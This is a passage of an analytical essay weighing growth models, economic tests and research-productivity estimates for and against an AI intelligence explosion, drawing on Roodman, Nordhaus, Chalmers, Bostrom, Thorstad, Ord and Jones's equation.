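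When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, an explosion to infinity was almost certain, with a median date of 2047. The 2026 version of his paper gives the same median.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. The model leaves out natural resources, and when he adds resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be a poor guide. He also points out that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which is a fair challenge to forecasters who treat 2% or 3% a year as normal.

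His model fits the recent past less well, because growth in recent decades has been steadier than the model implies. It also leaves out momentum. A few slow decades probably make another slow decade more likely, but in the model, future growth depends only on the current size of the economy. This omission could easily make the median date decades earlier.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is more dismissive, arguing that fitting growth models to historical data is often little more than curve fitting. It cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that American productivity has grown linearly over the past 130 years, with a single break around 1930. The essay predicts that AI will bring a series of S-curves that add up to a large but temporary acceleration.

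### Nordhaus's tests

In a study published in its final form in 2021, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked what should already be visible in economic statistics if information technology were bringing a singularity. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

He considered consumers first. If they spent a growing share of their money on the goods that were improving fastest, total growth would speed up. He found that this share had instead fallen slightly.

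In his second mechanism, firms replace workers with "information capital", such as computers and software. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, improving capital earns a growing share of income, and the slow growth of the workforce limits the economy less and less. If it is below 1, labour continues to limit growth. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth in his simulation becomes extremely high after about 70 years. The rate of innovation never changes in this model, as *Failed Singularity Model* observes, so the model describes a slower process than Good's loop.

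Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since rerun three of them as part of a set of twelve indicators, with results as of 1 July 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rising | Fail: growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
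| Capital's share of income rising | Pass | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fail: the ratio fell slowly | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Pass | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | Fail | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus extrapolated from the two tests that passed and put the singularity about a century or more away. The Stanford researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

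Their "strong evidence" comes from comparing each indicator with what it would probably have been if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that has risen slowly at the same pace since before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence, and they say that capital's share of income is continuing its historical trend. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, give another reason for caution. The few firms that build the leading AI models have a large effect on national figures, so a rising capital share may be poor evidence of whether other firms are replacing workers.

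Productivity is the most direct test, and economists disagree about the latest figures. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, believes American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* replies that output grew at about its 2013–2019 pace while hours worked grew much more slowly. Firms shedding surplus labour after a disruption would produce the same figures. Capital growth also slowed, which is odd if firms were replacing workers with machines. The Stanford tracker's July update found no break in productivity growth.

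These results count against a singularity already under way across the economy. They are much less informative about an intelligence explosion that starts inside a few AI laboratories, because it would barely show up in national statistics until other firms used what the laboratories had developed.

### When a trend is worth extending

People can reasonably extend a curve when they know what produced it and can check that the same process is still at work. Kurzweil's forecast for the ARPANET met this condition, because the network grew as people joined it, and in the mid-1980s nearly everybody in the world had yet to join.

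Von Foerster's curve depended on a larger population producing better technology and better technology producing a larger population. The second part failed when people began to turn extra output into higher incomes instead of larger families. The total population appeared to follow the formula until the mid-1990s, but somebody who watched birth rates would have seen the formula failing about twenty years earlier.

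Machines could restart Kremer's mechanism if extra output can pay for more machine researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. But none of the growth since 10,000 BCE came from machines doing research on their own, so the historical curve can't show how much each additional machine researcher would contribute.

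## Intelligence as a quantity that grows

David Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on what designers can do, rather than on historical curves. He argues that each generation of designers, whether people or machines, could design a better one. This treats intelligence as a quantity, so that one system can have 10% more of it than another, and much of the dispute over his argument is about whether that makes sense.

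### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers expects human-level AI within centuries. He allows decades for AI to surpass the most intelligent human, and decades more for it to become far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle deny that a simulated brain would understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

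Whether machines go beyond human level depends on how engineers make them. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't improve the method to get cleverer children, and a perfect copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, and Chalmers thought learning or artificial evolution could produce human-level AI. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step in his argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

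The last step is Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. The loop continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would still improve on the last, but none would get more than about 21% above the starting point.

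Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the loop itself, but adds that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He gives brief positive evidence for it. Alan Turing's design ability was, he thinks, only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

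Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He accepts that the thesis may have held at some points in the past. But he denies that it would keep holding through a long process of self-improvement, and one data point can't show that it would.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. He says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could restate the argument purely in terms of design ability, but then Turing's computers would have to be good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. Nor is it obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, and his having designed a computer is a good reason to think he was much better.

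These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support, though they don't show that it is false. AI systems now help write the code for their successors, so researchers can at least begin to measure how design ability grows, which nobody could do with Turing's machines.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) breaks the problem into two parts:

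rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, and doubling its intelligence, I, doubles the effort it supplies. In the table below, effort is always a tenth of I.

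| Intelligence (I) | Effort | Gain per month if recalcitrance is always 1 | Gain per month if recalcitrance is 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 (10%) | 0.4 (20%) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 (10%) | 1.6 (40%) |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 (10%) | 6.4 (80%) |

With constant recalcitrance, the gain is proportional to I, so the percentage rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance is 1/I, each unit of intelligence takes less effort to add as the machine improves. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so the gain is proportional to I². The percentage rate then doubles whenever intelligence doubles, and growth is hyperbolic.

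The speed of growth depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence (I) increases. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence takes about 46 months to grow from 1 to 100. If recalcitrance is 1/I, the same growth takes 9.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at month 10. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, reaching 100 takes 180 months.

A pure I² curve that became infinite at 18 months, as Bostrom's own example does, would take nine months to double. His takes 7.5, so he must have included something else. His figures fit this equation:

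dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

The 1 in the brackets represents the work of people, which continues at a constant rate, and the I represents the work of the machine. People working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. When the machine starts contributing as much as they do, progress immediately becomes twice as fast, and then keeps speeding up.

All this depends on recalcitrance falling as 1/I, which Bostrom expects on historical grounds. He supposes that, before machines contribute much, the capacity of computer systems doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with better software. If the same effort adds twice as much capacity in each period as in the one before, each unit of capacity must take half as much effort.

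Thorstad thinks this misreads the history in two ways. Research effort wasn't constant, since doubling chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and chip capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's equation would then not even give exponential growth.

The point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors per year for eighteen times the effort. Effort per doubling rose, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is effort per unit, and effort per added transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. It fell more slowly than 1/I, but still fast enough for Bostrom's equation to produce hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's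 case therefore depends mostly on his other point, that transistors are a bad measure of intelligence.

Bostrom also lists ways recalcitrance could be low at the crucial time. Engineers might simplify a simulated brain so that it runs faster, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough for an explosion. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* similarly objects that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains that developers have probably already used up.

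### Transistors, chess and weather forecasts

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find that implausible, and argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

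His main evidence is historical. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in several fields. From 1957 to 2019, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, while their computing power grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

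Weather forecasting followed the same pattern. The American weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and the forecasts improved by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing.

In all these cases, exponential growth in computing went with roughly linear improvement. Thorstad infers that if intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require it to grow faster still.

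Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. The 88% figure is probably too high, because programs improved as machines got faster, and a simple comparison attributes both gains to hardware. The chess record is therefore not evidence about hardware alone, and a self-improving system could work on its software too.

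Ord's more basic objection is that Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, defined so that a player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds of winning. On the usual Elo scale, a tenfold difference in strength is always 400 points, so a player who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but tenfold per decade in strength.

After this conversion, the gain of 37.6 points a year in Thompson and colleagues' figures means that strength grew by about 24% a year, doubling roughly every 3.2 years. Over the 62 years, chess programs became around 670,000 times as strong. The same games support both descriptions, so the chess record can't show that progress is linear rather than exponential.

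Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and said that nobody had provided a plausible one. Strength at chess seems to qualify. But he also asked why a gain on such a measure should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The conversion doesn't help answer that question, because a chess program that became 670,000 times stronger did not become any better at writing chess programs.

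The weather figures are harder to dismiss, because a degree is not a logarithm of anything more basic. Someone could choose a different measure, such as how many days ahead a forecast stays useful, but they would need to explain why it was better.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord works out which conclusions depend on the choice of scale. If a measure of capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. If the measure grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially. Nobody can say whether AI progress is exponential or faster than exponential without first choosing a scale and defending the choice.

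By contrast, if a quantity has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it passes every limit before a certain date, its logarithm has one at the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time.

This result is neat but hard to use, because it concerns what happens at infinity. Ord accepts that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation.

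Rankings also stay the same when the scale changes, as long as higher scores on the old scale remain higher on the new one. A chess program passes the human champion on the same day whether one measures Elo or strength, but the distance between their scores is not preserved. Chalmers requires machines to be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. With a mouse at 1 and a person at 1,000, the machine has to score 1,999 if distance means a difference and 1,000,000 if it means a ratio.

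The proportionality thesis has the same weakness. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. On a logarithmic scale that also starts at 1, the gains are 9.5%, then 8.7%, then 8.0%, which looks like diminishing returns. Yet the machines are the same, and they improve without limit on both scales.

Chalmers recognised this problem, writing in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considered only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough. This is of limited help, because people often have a clear sense of which of two systems is more intelligent but hardly any sense of whether the difference is 10% or 40%.

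Bostrom's equation can still hold after a change of scale, but only if one converts both effort and recalcitrance. Thorstad is right that recalcitrance rises if one measures chips logarithmically, since each doubling then counts as the same gain but takes more effort than the last. However, a machine's effort may no longer be proportional to its score on that scale. If twice the chip capacity lets machines do twice as much research, effort doubles with every fixed step up the scale, and the equation still reaches infinity on the same date. The real disagreement is about how much more research a better machine gets done, which no choice of scale can settle.

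### Infinity on a narrow test

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system might get 10% of its tasks wrong and improve by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks that go wrong | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
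| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | Infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line to zero in month 10, so the average number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite that month. This only means that the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because one goes to infinity while the other stops at zero.

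Physicists met the same problem in 1916, when Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole whose equations reached infinity at its edge and at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the infinity at the edge came from his choice of coordinates. Ord calls this kind a coordinate singularity, and thinks that measures of AI could have them too.

Ord is particularly wary of the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to track progress. It estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. Ord considers this somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, but only for the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. Such a system would be very useful, but it might still be unable to keep learning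 on the job or to learn from a few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems with much less computing.

Faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. It could mean that models are getting better at everything, or only that they are eliminating their last few errors on a limited set of tasks. To tell which, researchers would have to test models on harder tasks and on different abilities.

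### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Anyone who uses one of these scales assumes there is a single thing to measure. Ord notes that even researchers who believe in intelligence don't agree on what it is. They test many abilities separately, and somebody then has to decide how much each should count. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently rather than the ability to do any particular thing. A program that needs a million games to learn chess and a child who needs fifty might play equally well, but in Chollet's view the child is far more intelligent.

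Thorstad shares some of these doubts but grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea, because he wants to base his case on growth rates.

Chalmers thinks his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only one ability, such as programming, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. This ability must also be connected to something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, but the connection can be indirect. A brilliant programmer might be bad at biology but still able to build a machine that is good at it. If programming ability explodes, scientific ability can then explode too.

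He admits that nobody knows how closely such abilities go together, especially in machines, and that the connection is more plausible for science than for happiness. Ord describes one way the connection could fail. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems where a computer can check the answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Performance may stop improving on the many problems that have no such check. AI could then become vastly more efficient and still be worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

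The recent models that count AI labour do not need to measure intelligence, because they assume that AI can already do research as well as people. Ord says that they describe a "labour explosion", which he treats as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence. Labour is easier to define than intelligence, but it is still hard to count, because a thousand copies of one researcher may get less done than a thousand different researchers.

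Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. In their model, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power (computing power adjusted for software efficiency). A commenter on their announcement objected that doubling computing power doesn't make ChatGPT's answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies of the AI would work on different problems at the same time, so the quality of a single answer is the wrong comparison.

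He asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones. A laboratory that hired people instead would have to settle for weaker candidates as it ran out of good ones. The commenter agreed that a few more Avas would each add roughly as much as the first, but expected a company full of them to share all her blind spots.

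Neither of them had evidence from a real laboratory, and the answer probably depends on the number of copies. Ten Avas could easily do almost ten times the work of one. Ten thousand are much less likely to do ten thousand times as much, or to argue with one another as usefully as ten thousand different people would.

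## Recursive self-improvement and diminishing returns

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better ones, speeds up only if the growth in AI labour outweighs two obstacles. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and as they solve the easier problems, harder ones remain. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that economists use to describe this balance.

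### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. As Ord writes it,

growth in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, and growth in A is the amount it gains in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

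The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^β. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate produced by a team of fixed size falls by a factor of 2^β, which is a drop of about 29% when β is 0.5.

In this model, a fixed number of researchers can't even keep technology growing exponentially. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by arguing that better technology had allowed the population to grow, and with it the supply of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by about λ/β per cent a year. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research.

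### Replacing the researchers with software

With AI, software can take the place of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop as one in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce.

To put the loop into Jones's equation, modellers such as Tom Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Ord cites, let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a laboratory gets twice as much research work out of the same computing power. The total amount of AI labour is then

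L = C × A

where C is the computing power that the laboratory gives to AI research. Substituting this for L gives

growth in A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, the type of growth depends on the exponent of A. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower one gives slower growth, and a higher one gives hyperbolic growth. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, so the loop accelerates if the returns to research are above 1.

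For example, suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5 and the software becomes twice as efficient. The laboratory now has twice as much AI labour, which does about 1.62 times as much useful research, but the next improvements are about 1.41 times as hard to find. Because research output has risen more than the difficulty, the percentage growth rate rises by about 15%, and the next doubling arrives sooner.

Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, in models where AI labour speeds up Moore's law.

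### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. This is a continuous rate, so if it never changed, A would multiply by about 2.7 each year. The solution of the equation is

A = (1 − (λ − β)t)^(−1/(λ − β))

where t is the number of years, except when λ equals β and growth is simply exponential. The first three columns of results below use λ = 0.7. The last column shows a team of fixed size, whose members don't multiply when the software improves.

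| Year | Loop, β = 0.5 | Loop, β = 0.7 | Loop, β = 0.9 | Fixed team, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 | 9 |
| 5 | Infinite | 148 | 32 | 12.3 |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before when β is 0.5, and about 15% more when β is 0.9. After one year the three loops are still close together, but after four years the fastest is about 165 times as far along as the slowest.

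The middle case, steady exponential growth, requires λ and β to be exactly equal, a condition economists call a "knife-edge". That would be a remarkable coincidence, so in this model a self-improvement loop with constant computing power will probably either speed up or slow down.

A loop that slows down can still achieve a lot. With β at 0.9, software becomes 32 times as efficient in five years. If computing power also grows, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually stops falling and settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of computing power, or 3.5 times with these numbers. If people did the research instead, and their numbers grew as fast as computing power, software efficiency would grow only about 0.8 times as fast as the number of researchers.

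The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true anywhere. Suppose instead that AI labour adds to the work of a fixed number of people, and that AI and people each supply half of the total. If AI efficiency doubles, total labour rises by only 50%. With λ at 0.7, this produces about a third more research, which isn't enough to make up for problems that are 41% harder. The growth rate rises only when AI supplies more than β/λ of the labour, or about 71% in this example. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research without the loop accelerating its progress, even with returns to research well above 1.

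All these figures describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion". When A reaches 3,125, the laboratory can run 3,125 times as many AI researchers as at the start, but they need not be any more intelligent. To produce machines far more intelligent than people, this larger workforce must also discover how to build a better kind of researcher.

### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole, and concluded that research productivity "is falling sharply everywhere we look". For the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person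 growing at the same rate.

Their most famous example is the eighteen-fold rise in the research needed for each doubling under Moore's law, a figure Thorstad used against Bostrom.

Falling research productivity is one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis, and he gives other examples of it. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

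Thorstad also considers whether AI researchers might escape diminishing returns. Research gets harder partly because people must learn more before they reach the frontier of their field, and he grants that machines are good at handling large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that the main difficulty lies in the problems themselves, because any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first. Even a small loss of productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

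The compounding can speed growth up or slow it down, depending on β. Over ten doublings of software efficiency, the laboratory's AI labour grows 1,024-fold and, with λ at 0.7, does 128 times as much useful research. If β is 0.5, research becomes 32 times as hard, so the percentage growth rate quadruples. If β is 0.9, research becomes 512 times as hard, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was. Returns diminish steeply in both cases, with each doubling taking more research than the last.

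Moore's law is a surprising example for Thorstad to use, because it implies returns to research far above the threshold. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of about 5. The same rough calculation for the American economy gives 0.27, since Erdil and colleagues report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%.

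Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but one ratio is almost twenty times the other. To predict what a loop would do, one has to know how much improvement each doubling of effort still produces, not only that research productivity is falling. Chips are a doubtful model for software, since the money and factories behind them grew along with the number of researchers.

### Whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion

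Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, made this reply to Thorstad in 2024, in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short version of Thorstad's paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sevilla said that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. The models give this result even though they assume ideas get harder to find.

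He was relying on a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu about the whole economy, where the condition for an explosion is different. In the software loop, computing power is fixed and better software is the only source of extra labour, so the returns to research must exceed 1. A growing economy can also build more computers and factories. Suppose that doubling all these inputs, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^α at a given level of technology. Doubling the research effort also multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, using Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States. Output then more than doubles if α is above 0.68, which allows a still larger increase in inputs in the next round.

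This explains how growth can be explosive even when returns to research are only 0.32. The result depends heavily on α, since most of the increase in output comes from the additional machines and workers.

Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They are one of his five reasons for doubt, and he wants a strong argument that overcomes all five. He also objected that Sevilla was discussing an economic singularity, an idea economists generally regard as fringe, whereas his own paper is about machine intelligence. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw no real distinction between the two, because economists think innovation is the main cause of long-run growth.

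Thorstad is right that the two claims are different, because an economy that grows by 30% a year might contain no machine cleverer than its engineers. But Sevilla's point about diminishing returns applies to both, because the software loop has the same mathematical structure with A redefined. A model that includes both λ and β already accounts for falling research productivity, so citing it as a further reason to expect a slowdown counts the same evidence twice.

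They also disagreed about history. Sevilla said that accelerating growth had been normal for most of the human past and that China had recently grown by 10% a year. Thorstad answered that 10% a year is fast but not accelerating, and that the fastest sustained growth anybody has seen is exponential. He was right about China. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with him about the longer record, and estimates of population and output over past millennia support Greenblatt. Thorstad allows in his paper that world population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century.

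The Foundation for American Innovation offers a more useful criticism because it examines the economic model in detail. In its essay, it makes three main objections to Erdil and Besiroglu.

The essay argues that returns to research are unlikely to stay at 0.32 while the number of AI workers soars. Each additional worker adds less when nothing else changes, so without a major technological breakthrough the returns would probably fall towards zero. This is a reasonable worry about any version of the model, including the one for AI software, because economists have estimated these exponents from fairly modest changes. The research input in the American data grew roughly thirtyfold over 66 years, while the software loop in the worked example multiplies its labour by 3,125 in four years. Nobody has observed how λ changes under growth on that scale.

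The essay also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria might invest its revenue in better ways of making pizza and grow faster and faster, but people eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help make them. This is a stronger objection to explosive growth in output than to the software loop, because AI research largely uses its own product. A more efficient AI model can immediately work on the next improvement in efficiency. Still, improvements in one part of AI, such as image recognition, may do little for the skills that AI research needs.

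The last objection is that people remain the final consumers. If owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse. Again, this affects the economy more than a laboratory, because a laboratory would use the additional research itself.

The essay accepts that an "intelligence explosion is coming" and that the argument from accumulating researchers might work for scientific knowledge, but its author struggles to imagine world output growing by 30% a year for long. Someone could accept all these objections and still expect the software loop to accelerate.

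In the model, growth in AI labour accelerates as long as AI can do all of AI research, λ is greater than β, and λ and β stay roughly constant. One commenter in the forum discussion asked Thorstad what evidence would persuade him, short of an intelligence explosion starting. Good measurements of λ and β for AI research would be an obvious candidate.

### Estimates for the American economy and for chess

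Measuring λ and β requires a record of research effort, a record of the resulting progress, and a way to separate the two exponents. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research, as in the calculations for chips and the American economy. This only approximates λ/β, and the estimate can be badly wrong if λ is small or if growth hasn't yet reached a steady rate.

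Erdil and colleagues compared this shortcut with more careful statistics. For the American economy, they used Bloom and colleagues' figures and allowed for random good and bad years. They estimated λ/β at about 0.25, close to the simple ratio. But they couldn't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers makes no difference to progress.

Productivity and research effort both rose steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data would show the same two trends if many more researchers were chasing ever harder ideas or if progress were steady and unrelated to the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues think that anyone who believes research drove American productivity needs other reasons to believe it. This is a problem for Thorstad as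 well as his opponents, because the same data are among the main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Computer chess provided a better test. Volunteers have improved Stockfish, a free chess program, since 2013 by trying out changes in large numbers of test games. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests the volunteers completed each day. They measured progress by converting gains in Elo rating into savings in computing, with about 99 points counting as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 data points, and the number of tests varied enough for them to estimate the two exponents separately.

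They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so λ/β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above it. Efficiency had grown by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. On the fitted exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency gains of only about 19% a year in the long run. The faster growth would have come from the program's early years, when improvements were easier to find.

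Even in this estimate, progress may cause effort as well as result from it, because volunteers may run more tests when they see a promising idea. Better statistics can't remove this weakness. The number of tests also only roughly tracks the number of researchers, since a volunteer with more computers can run more tests without having more ideas.

### Estimates for AI software

Records for AI research are much thinner. Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement each for computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They also used a single rate for each of two older kinds of software. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits add up in simple proportion. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers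 on each subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | λ/β, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

One observation can't determine two exponents, so Erdil and colleagues combined it with a prior assumption about which values were likely. This assumption was very broad, centred on λ/β = 1 and ranging from about 0.03 to 37. The observation narrowed the range a lot, but the result still depends partly on the assumption, and there is no way to check whether the model fits.

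All four central estimates are above 1, which is some support for an accelerating loop. The whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers, and their rate of improvement is a guess. It is based on another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

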